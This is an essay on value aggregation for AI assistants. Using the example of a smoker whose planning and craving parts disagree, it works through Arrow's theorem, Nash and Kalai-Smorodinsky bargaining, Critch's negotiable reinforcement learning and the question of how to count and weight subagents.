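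Most people therefore seem to settle their conflicts by some method other than majority voting among criteria. Arrow's theorem still applies to an AI that has to combine its parts' rankings. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to the individual decision-taker in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who has two souls in his breast. *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau, 2010) describes Krause's later model, in which a person ranks options along several dimensions and has a "character", a method for choosing from those rankings. Two people with identical parts could then differ in character, and experience can change the rankings. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka, 1991) discusses the common assumption that theories of individual choice have far fewer difficulties than theories of collective choice. That assumption is hard to maintain if an individual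 also has to combine conflicting rankings.

The difficulty grows when an AI serves many people, each with several parts. List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* proves a version of Arrow's theorem for groups whose members each have several rankings. Here, one dimension can dominate all the others, just as one person can. For example, an AI might avoid cycles by always siding with each person's planning part.

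### Which conditions suit parts

Arrow designed his conditions for citizens, and some of them are less compelling for parts of a mind. He wanted a rule that works whatever people prefer, because citizens are free to change their tastes. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this demand makes no sense for moral values, since a value can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same may be true of a craving for cigarettes, which would no longer be the same craving if it turned into an aversion to them.

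However, dropping the condition helps less than it seems to. The assistant's developers need one rule for many smokers, whose cravings differ. An AI that isn't sure it has read a brain correctly also needs a rule that gives sensible results for a range of possible readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that related impossibility theorems hold even for a single fixed set of rankings.

The case for banning dictators is weaker within one person than among citizens. A citizen whose wishes never count has a serious complaint. But if the smoker has considered what she would gain by satisfying her craving and still wants her planning part to prevail, letting it prevail may be what she values as a whole. The ban matters more if she has no such settled view.

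The condition that comparisons of two options ignore all others is probably the easiest to give up. It prevents the rule from using third options to judge how strongly a part prefers one thing to another. Nash's solution violates it, because comparing gum with abstaining requires knowing each part's starting point. So does the *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher each member ranks it. In elections, voters can easily cheat under this rule by ranking their favourite's main rival last. Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. A brain scan might avoid the problem by measuring the parts' rankings directly instead of relying on honest reports.

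More information about the parts can also help. In the table above, the rule could rank options by their middle grade and choose gum. Such a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, adjusted for grades, but only if "good" means about the same to every part. Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen showed that using utilities to measure the strength of each member's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between members. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The smoker's parts at least share a brain, so the strengths of their preferences may be easier to compare, though a signal showing how strongly each part influences her behaviour wouldn't be enough to compare them.

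A cycle doesn't always mean that the rule has failed. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare a dictator who wants to choose as the citizens would with a panel of doctors choosing a treatment. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the dictator may have to accept it. The doctors all want what is best for one patient, so their choices should be as consistent as an individual's. If the smoker's parts are like doctors who disagree about what will make her life go well, a cycle means that the AI hasn't yet found the answer. But if the parts want different things for their own sake, there may be no consistent answer.

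### Rankings of gambles

Ku's proposal for combining the values of different people, and those of a person's possible future selves, also began with rankings. The smoker's original two parts rank the options in opposite orders, with gum in the middle for both. A rule that uses only these rankings can't distinguish gum worth 7 to one part and 6 to the other from gum worth 1 to each. In the second case, both parts would prefer a coin flip between abstaining and smoking to gum. For this reason, a reader's criticism led Ku to accept that the rankings must cover gambles as well as outcomes.

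Once the planning part ranks gum equal to a 70% chance of abstaining and a 30% chance of smoking, its value of 7 for gum follows from that ranking. The craving part's 6 follows in the same way. An AI with these rankings can use Nash's solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it still has to choose weights to use a weighted sum.

In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the same reader also objected that the result depends on which outcomes the AI treats as distinct. For example, if a Borda count gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, all three of the smoker's options get 4 points. Suppose the AI instead lists mint gum and fruit gum separately, and both parts like mint slightly better. First place is now worth 4 points, so mint gum gets 3 + 3 = 6, abstaining and smoking get 5 each, and fruit gum gets 4. Mint gum wins only because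 the AI listed the two flavours separately. Ku replied that the first version assumes a given list of outcomes, from an oracle or from the AI's model of the world.

### Coalitional agency and the cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks weighted sums are wrong for coalitions even when the weights are known. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in strict proportion to how much of it they get, and want to create one agent that serves them both. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer an even split. If it gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets every cake. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets them, so the slightest incentive could send them all to one person.

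The smoker's assistant would have the same problem if gum didn't exist. Over ten Fridays, a weighted sum would either be highest when one part gets all ten or be the same for every division. Nash's product would be highest when each part gets five, since 50 × 50 is larger than, say, 60 × 40.

One reply is that Alice and Bob shouldn't mind if one of them gets all the cake. If they value cake in proportion to the amount they get, each would accept a fair gamble for all of it. An agent with equal weights would give the cake to whoever is easier to supply, and if neither knows in advance who that will be, both can expect more than half. If each extra slice mattered less than the one before, a weighted sum would divide the cake anyway. This is a good answer for idealised agents, but Ngo responds that Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about how hard they are to supply, and that whoever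 found out they were getting nothing would have a reason to abandon the deal.

The preference for fairness also makes Nash's rule break Harsanyi's condition on the combined preferences. Nash's product gives 25 to a coin flip between abstaining and smoking but 0 to either option by itself, and no utility function can rank a gamble above everything it might lead to. If the assistant applied the rule again after the coin came up for abstaining, the rule would recommend another flip. The assistant would therefore have to apply it once to a whole plan and then keep to the result. Ngo, following the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, thinks rational agents should be able to commit themselves to fairness in this way.

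Ngo's 2025 proposal, *coalitional agency*, treats agents as made of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that contain smaller subagents of their own. The subagents bargain over how to make decisions, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. They should prefer *incentive-compatible* procedures, under which each does best by being honest, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For larger agents, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to combine values. Prediction markets can't settle values, because no later observation shows which value was correct. He favours Newberry and Ord's lottery for the votes. He describes the whole proposal as a rough sketch.

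His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* assumes that goals act as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, though it notes that this is less plausible for simpler subagents. If the smoker's craving only responds to a lighter, for example, it can't bid in an auction or misreport its utility.

### Whether the parts have to be honest

If the assistant has to ask the parts for their utilities, the outcome depends on their honesty. Under a weighted sum, the craving part could get cigarettes by claiming that they are worth 20. Under Nash's solution, it gains nothing by exaggerating all its utilities by the same factor, but lying about gum can help. If it says that gum is worth 4 to it instead of 6, the solution mixes in a one-in-six chance of smoking. The craving part's true expected utility then rises from 6 to about 6.67, while the planning part's falls from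 7 to about 5.83.

An AI that reads the utilities directly from the brain does not have this problem. Ngo assumes that agents can generally learn each other's utilities only by asking, which would not be true with a reliable scan. Newberry and Ord make a similar point about their imaginary parliament, where one can stipulate that delegates don't misrepresent their preferences. With direct access, the developers could choose the aggregation rule that best serves the person, even if members of a real committee would try to manipulate it.

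But the assistant's actions also affect the brain that it will read later. If a worse craving on Friday reliably leads to a more generous deal the next week, ordinary learning could make the cravings worse, even if the craving part doesn't plan it. Later scans would then accurately show a stronger craving that the assistant had helped to create. To reduce this risk, the developers could base the deal on what the parts valued before it began, and avoid revising it based on how intensely she craved a cigarette that week.

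Honest readings also don't guarantee that the parts will keep an agreement. Even if gum is the right compromise, the craving part may still take control on the terrace and smoke. Ngo's concern with stable procedures is useful for working out how the assistant can help her carry out a plan, but the plan could be the best one for her even if she often fails to follow it.

### When the parts expect different things

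Harsanyi's theorem, as described so far, assumes that everyone agrees about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what changes when two parties who jointly own a machine disagree about them. The parties might be two nations, or a couple with a domestic robot. They want a policy for the machine that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs.

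In Critch's example, a robot will find a cake and can split it or give it all to Alice or Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting it. A robot that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their values can't follow this policy.

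Critch proves that after observing *o*, a Pareto optimal machine chooses its next action to maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂],

where *w* is each party's starting weight, *P(o)* is the probability that the party's beliefs gave to the observation, and *E[u]* is the utility that the party now expects. Whoever predicts better gains influence. If both parties have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal, the weights stay in their original proportion, and Harsanyi's sum returns as a special case.

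Suppose the smoker is about to spend a weekend without nicotine. Her planning part is 80% sure that she will feel fine, and her craving part is 80% sure that she will be miserable. If she feels fine, the planning part's weight becomes four times the craving part's. The weighted sums are 40 for abstaining, 34 for gum and 10 for smoking, so the assistant should help her abstain from then on. If she is miserable, the craving part's weight becomes four times the planning part's. Smoking then scores 40 against 31 for gum, so the assistant should buy cigarettes. Both parts would welcome this policy in advance, because each is 80% sure of getting its favourite option and so expects a score of 8, more than it would get from gum.

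They can't both be right. If the true chance of a good weekend is 50%, the policy gives each part an average of 5, and both would do better with gum. An assistant that knows how withdrawal usually goes shouldn't arrange a bet that it expects to harm both parts. People sometimes have the right to make bad bets, but it's hard to see why the smoker's health should depend on a bet between two parts of her brain.

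The parts can even want the same thing because of this kind of disagreement. Both may want to accept an invitation to the terrace, the planning part because it expects her to hold out and the craving part because it expects her to give in. Under either Arrow's or Critch's conditions, the assistant would go along with them. It would do better to work out what will probably happen on the terrace and then ask what each part would want given that.

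Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, and calls this assumption critical. Two parts of a brain that haven't shared what they know don't satisfy it. A Pareto optimal policy also needn't be fair, since it can serve only one party. Critch lists finding a method that rewards honest reports as an unsolved problem.

The result may be more useful for describing how people change than for deciding what is good for them. Critch suggests that if a person is roughly a mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, shifting weight towards the outlook that predicts better might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. After a pleasant weekend without cigarettes, the smoker might feel that she has discovered what she had wanted all along. Such a shift would be part of her interaction rule.

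The assistant should correct the subagents' beliefs before combining their values. The subagents would then agree about the odds, and nothing that happened at the weekend would change their relative weights. The assistant would still have to choose those weights.

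## How many subagents, and how much each counts

Before the assistant can weigh the smoker's parts, it has to decide how many there are. Suppose a more detailed scan leads it to describe her craving as two parts, because two regions of her brain each value abstaining at 0, gum at 6 and smoking at 10. She behaves exactly as before, but the sum and the Nash solution now give different answers:

| How the AI describes the craving | Sum for abstaining, gum and smoking | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
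| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One part | 10, 13, 10 | Gum every time | 91% gum, 9% smoking |
| Two parts | 10, 19, 20 | 83% gum, 17% smoking | 91% gum, 9% smoking |
| Two parts with half the weight each | 10, 13, 10 | Gum every time | 91% gum, 9% smoking |

Both bargaining solutions here count each part's worst option as zero. With two craving parts, Nash's product includes the craving's gain twice. If she smokes with probability *t* and otherwise chews gum, the assistant maximises (7 − 7*t*)(6 + 4*t*)², which is largest when *t* is 1/6. Adding the second craving part doesn't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it gives every part the same share of its maximum, and a copy's share always equals the original's.

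The result of drawing lots also depends on how many parts there are. With two craving parts out of three, each craving part expects 6.67 from the draw, more than the 6 it would get from gum, so neither has a reason to agree to gum any more.

### When two parts are really one

Newberry and Ord describe a similar problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, which comes in ten equally plausible versions, and 10% confident in egoism. If she follows the most likely theory, she will act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9% of her confidence. In a parliament where delegates vote as individuals, it makes no difference whether the 90 utilitarians form one group or ten groups of nine.

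The general remedy is to make copies share one weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this *clone independence*. Their version of Nash's solution raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Splitting a party of weight 0.5 into copies of weight 0.2 and 0.3 changes nothing, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves a similar result for its own method of combining subagents. There, the replacements can differ from each other, as long as they combine into the original subagent and their weights add up to its weight.

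But the AI still has to decide which parts should share a weight. Suppose one part of the smoker wants nicotine and values abstaining at 0, gum at 6 and smoking at 10, while another part wants company and values them at 0, 0 and 10. If each part gets full weight, smoking wins with 20, against 13 for gum and 10 for abstaining. If these two parts share a single weight, all three options score 10.

One could test whether the parts are copies by looking for something that satisfies only one of them, such as a friend who stays inside with her. Finding it would show that the parts want different things, but not that together they should count twice as much as the planning part. The planning part might also divide into concerns about health, money and independence. If the AI split it into three parts with the same utilities and left the craving whole, abstaining would win with 30 against 27 for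 gum.

Anatomy doesn't determine the number of subagents either. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* describes the brain's hemispheres as a team of rivals with the same goals. If each hemisphere contained both a planner and a craver, every score would double and gum would still score highest. Copying subagents can change the result only if some are copied more than others. *Overlapping Minds*, a section of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, points out that anyone who believes in a left-brain mind and a right-brain mind must also accept a front-brain mind and a back-brain mind. Those four minds would overlap, so an AI that added up their wishes would count the same brain tissue twice.

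### Number, weight and scale

In a weighted sum, a group of identical parts contributes

number of parts × weight of each × scale of their utilities × utility of the option.

Two craving parts with a weight of 1 each therefore add as much to the sum as one part with a weight of 2, or one part with a weight of 1 whose utilities are all twice as large. An AI's developers might carefully justify equal weights and still get the wrong answer because the AI counted one part too many or measured one part's utilities in smaller units.

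Nash's solution doesn't depend on the scale of each subagent's utilities, but it still can't distinguish the number of subagents from their weights. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the solutions with unequal weights are exactly those produced by copying the parties in the ordinary solution. Giving the craving twice the planning part's weight is therefore equivalent to counting two cravings.

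*Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) showed that whether copying a subagent affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on how the copies benefit. The solution stays the same if each copy can gain as much as the original did, a result that *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) recounts, but it changes if the copies have to divide the original's gains between them. If the smoker's two cravings had to divide the gains, they would together need twice as much as the planning part, and she would smoke about 44% of the time. The original result fits her better, because one cigarette can satisfy both cravings in full. Dividing the gains might be more realistic for two parts that compete for her free evenings.

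### Comparing utilities inside one brain

To add up the parts' utilities, the AI needs to know whether a utility of 10 for the craving part matters as much as a utility of 10 for the planning part. The same difficulty arises when comparing utilities between people. Sevilla (2009) links this difficulty to the old problem of how anyone can objectively know another person's mind, in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

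In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers how people should make decisions when their values may change. He argues that the standard methods of comparison fail even between one person's past, present and future selves, but thinks that a closely related method can work.

Harsanyi's method is to imagine being each party. The smoker could ask whether she would rather be herself abstaining on Monday or herself smoking on Friday. She remembers being both, which gives her an advantage over someone comparing two strangers. But Pettigrew doubts that a person deciding whether to have a child can accurately imagine being the parent they might become. The smoker also has to answer in one mood or the other, and that mood may affect her answer.

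Another method, the *zero-one rule*, sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and raises the utility of everything between it and his best outcome, so the rule implies that he values lemon ice cream more and more.

The smoker's utilities follow this rule, since each part's worst option is 0 and its best is 10. Suppose the assistant adds the option of smoking a whole packet. The craving part likes the packet as much as one cigarette, while the planning part ranks one cigarette exactly halfway between abstaining and the packet. The planning part's utilities become 10 for abstaining, 8.5 for gum, 5 for one cigarette and 0 for the packet, and the sums become 10, 14.5, 15 and 10. The assistant would now buy her a cigarette instead of gum because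 it had considered a worse option that it would never choose.

A more promising method is to find something that both parts value equally. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who has come to value conformity more since joining the police but says she values chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as before. He replies that any complete description of eating ice cream also includes her job, which she now values differently, so at most the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. A shared difference gives the two parts' values common units but not a common zero. That is enough for a weighted sum over the smoker's two existing parts, because moving one part's zero raises or lowers every option's total equally. Pettigrew also needs the zero, because in his problem different choices can lead to different selves.

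Suppose both of the smoker's parts prefer mint gum to fruit gum, by 0.2 on the planning part's scale and 0.1 on the craving part's. If this preference matters equally to both, the AI has to double all the craving part's numbers, and smoking then beats gum by 20 to 19. Both parts presumably learn about the flavour from the same taste system, so matching their scales this way is more plausible than it would be for two people. But one part might still care more about flavour than the other, and a craving part that cares only about nicotine would have no flavour preference to compare.

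Shared brain chemistry might help us compare the parts' pleasures. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, argue that neuroscientific evidence counts against Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. If pleasures don't differ in kind, we might be able to use a brain scanner to compare the pleasure of a cigarette with that of a walk in clean air. But much of what the planning part values, such as her being healthy in thirty years, isn't pleasure.

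The AI could choose a rule that doesn't compare the parts' utilities. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, whereas utilitarian and egalitarian solutions don't. With either of the first two, the AI would lose information about how much each part has at stake. If the craving is a mild whim one week and close to agony the next, but the ranking of gambles stays the same, both solutions give the same answer in both weeks.

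### Where the weights could come from

The best argument for equal shares is that nobody should lose their say because they have to share a body. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) imagines that you are a poet who rises early and your friend Doug is a punk musician who drinks until dawn. An evil scientist puts both personalities into one new body, with you in control by day and Doug by night. The scientist then gives you shared memories, many shared desires and finally a single life story, so that you each call the whole person "me". Sebo argues that none of these steps gives either of you the right to coerce the other, and that you still owe each other a fair compromise. He argues that the same is true of an ordinary person's day and night selves when they disagree about how to live.

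This is a strong argument for Doug, who has his own idea of a good life. But Sebo relies on John Rawls's conditions for justice, which include roughly similar powers and some benevolence as well as self-interest. A craving that responds only to lighters doesn't meet them. The worst result of equal shares is giving a passing urge as much weight as a lifelong commitment. Equal shares also bring back the problem of counting, since splitting a part gives it another share.

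The AI can measure each part's *influence on behaviour*, and weighting parts by it stops the developers from overruling what people actually do. But the craving part gains weight if the cue puts it in control more often. Once the smoker's friends light up on more than about 64% of her occasions, the weighted sum favours smoking, so under this method the assistant should buy cigarettes. More smoking could then strengthen the addiction and increase the craving part's weight further, so the method would favour feeding an addiction more as it got worse.

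The *strength of the neural signal* could be a better guide to how much is at stake, because a part of the brain may feel something intensely without controlling what the person does. Intense suffering seems to matter more than mild suffering. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, explores a hybrid view that gives the brain's hedonic subsystems, which produce pleasure and suffering, more weight than other subsystems that override them. This would protect the smoker if her planning subsystem ignored how miserable withdrawal made her.

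However, a signal may be strong only because the system producing it is easily triggered. Someone terrified of needles could have a much stronger signal against a vaccination than for it, yet be glad afterwards that she was vaccinated. A drug that amplified the signal would also give it more weight without making anything more important. Even if the brain uses a common currency to make choices, that currency might measure only how much each signal influences them.

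Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* objects that a weighted sum lets one small part of you "bully" the rest if it cares enough. For example, a part with 1% of the weight and a utility of 1,000 at stake contributes 10, which outweighs the 9.9 from the other 99% with a utility of 10 at stake. Newberry and Ord's parliament limits this, because a part can't get more delegates by claiming that everything is extremely important.

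The main attraction of *endorsement* is that it takes the weights from the person herself. Endorsement can also come in degrees. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything, but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. An AI that measured influence would give his frivolous side almost no weight, while one that asked him would give it a little more. Endorsement works worst when a person sincerely endorses something that is destroying her. Someone with an eating disorder might regard her wish to starve as her true self and her hunger as a weakness, and endorsement would give the hunger no weight.

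An agreement based on the parts' own *bargaining power* would be easier to keep, because a part that could do better alone has a reason to break an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party that gains little from an agreement is in a strong position, but they find it unclear what the alternative to agreement would be for moral theories. For the smoker, the alternative is taking turns, which gives each part 5, and bargaining from there leads to about 98% gum.

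Now suppose the craving part could threaten to make every abstinent day so miserable that abstaining would be worth nothing to the planning part. Without an agreement, the planning part would expect 0 and the craving part still 5. Under the Nash solution, she would then smoke 37.5% of the time, even if the craving part never carried out its threat. In a more vivid case from Sebo, Doug destroys your possessions, takes drugs that leave you catatonic the next day, and leaves a note promising worse unless you obey. If bargaining power determined how much each part counts, Doug would gain influence by doing this.

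Pettigrew suggests that past sacrifice can also give a self weight. His character Blandine gave up time with friends to prepare for a life in music, then lost interest and wanted to study physics, using qualifications that her earlier selves had worked for. He argues that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes those selves' preferences some weight. If the smoker breathes more easily on Friday because she endured a miserable month without cigarettes, the self who endured it may have a claim to some weight. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles on the grounds that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment. The objection is serious when a past self made the sacrifice for its own project and the present self never wanted the sacrifice.

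The person's own endorsement is the best basis for the weights when it is informed and lasts through changes of mood, because the other sources can give weight to things she has good reason to reject. Without it, equal weights are a reasonable starting point for parts that really have different goals. Influence and bargaining power mostly reflect the interaction rule, so they are better for predicting whether she will keep to a plan than for choosing one. The exact weights may not matter. Gum has the highest weighted sum for the smoker over a wide range of weights, and counting the craving twice changed the answer only because it moved the ratio just outside that range.

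### Compulsions and parts that want to do harm

Suppose a man gets up twenty times a night to check that the stove is off. If a part of him wants the house not to burn down, the rest of him wants that too, so the part needs no separate weight. If he checks only out of an urge, there may be no goal to weigh. His anxiety still matters because it is unpleasant for him, and treating it could help him more than driving him home from work to check the stove.

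The same reasoning applies to the smoker if, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she rejects her craving completely. If she partly values what she craves, such as the time with her friends, the assistant should count that as well as her discomfort.

A part that wants to hurt her is a different problem because it may fully qualify as an agent. Suppose she has a third part that thinks she deserves to be ill. Because smoking damages her, this part values it at 10 and the other options at 0. Smoking now has the highest total, with 20 against 13 for gum. The Nash solution is even worse, because it requires every part to gain something and only smoking gives the new part anything. Under it, she smokes two-thirds of the time, abstains the rest of the time and never chews gum.

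In both cases, the AI would be treating harm to the person as a benefit to her. It seems right to give the wish to harm her no weight, however influential or intense it is. Pettigrew's account of how to benefit the dead has a similar limit, since it covers only values that were permissible for them to hold. But an AI that can exclude values as harmful could also exclude a love of mountaineering. A climber accepts danger for the sake of something else, whereas the punishing part wants the harm itself. The AI should therefore ask whether a part would still want the outcome if that outcome did her no harm.

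If one of a part's wishes is excluded, its other wishes can still count. The punishing part might also want her to stop letting her family down, and she could endorse that. Similarly, on Sebo's account, Doug's threats don't cancel his claim to make music, and you may restrain him only as far as enforcing a fair arrangement requires. On that view, the assistant could throw away the smoker's cigarettes as part of a fair plan, but not simply because the planning part reached the assistant first.

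### Combining within people or across everyone

An AI that serves many people has to decide whether to combine each person's parts first or pool everyone's parts directly. Suppose a city must allow or ban smoking on bar terraces. A smoker's craving part prefers allowing it by 10 points, and her planning part prefers the ban by 6. Her neighbour, who has no inner conflict about it, prefers the ban by 3.

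| Method | For allowing smoking | For the ban | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool all the parts | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Allow |
| Average within each person, then add | (10 − 6)/2 = 2 | 3 | Ban |

The results differ because averaging splits one unit of weight among each person's parts, while pooling gives every part a full unit. The order of the steps doesn't cause the difference. If the AI added the smoker's two parts together, instead of averaging them, before turning to the neighbour, the smoker would prefer allowing smoking by 4 and would still win.

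Pooling therefore gives more influence to people with more parts. If the smoker's two parts both mildly preferred allowing smoking, by 2 each, they would outvote the neighbour 4 to 3. People could also gain influence by describing themselves as many parts, even if the division was made up.

Taken to an extreme, pooling would depend on speculative counts of what is inside a brain. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine whether brains contain conscious subsystems separate from the person who reports experiences. They calculate an expected 68,801 conscious subjects in each human brain, using a probability of 0.2 for each of two premises and for the claim that groups of 10,000 neurons are conscious. They give the supporting claims very low credence and don't recommend acting on the idea. Conscious subsystems might also have no feelings that are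 good or bad for them, let alone views about smoking on terraces. But if the count rose in proportion to the number of neurons, pooling would give someone with 10% more neurons about 10% more say.

In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku outlines a two-stage method, although its first stage combines each person's possible continuations rather than their present parts. One argument for two stages is that trade-offs within a life seem different from trade-offs between lives. In *Prioritarianism*, Agmon and Hitchens (2019) discuss the common objection that giving extra weight to whoever is worse off wrongly treats these two kinds of trade-off alike. Someone choosing between another person's possible futures may reason prudently on that person's behalf. If the smoker gives up Friday's cigarette and her health improves, she benefits from her own sacrifice. Her neighbour's better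 health wouldn't compensate her in the same way.

Sebo's story is the hardest case for the two-stage method. Before the scientist intervenes, you and Doug count as two people. Afterwards, you both want the same things as before and, on Sebo's view, still owe each other justice, but the method gives each of you half a vote. It is hard to see why the scientist's assault should halve your say. If a brain really contained two complete lives like these, it would be fair to count them as two people.

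A two-stage method can also hide which subagents lose. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. The smoker might benefit overall from every policy the city adopts while the same part of her loses each time. This may not matter if that part is only a craving she rejects, but if it is the part that values her friends, the AI has probably combined her values badly in the first stage.

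For most people, the two-stage method with equal weight for each person is the better default. It lets the AI revise its count of someone's parts without changing how much that person counts relative to everyone else. The smoker should have one vote about the terrace, whether or not she is conflicted about cigarettes.
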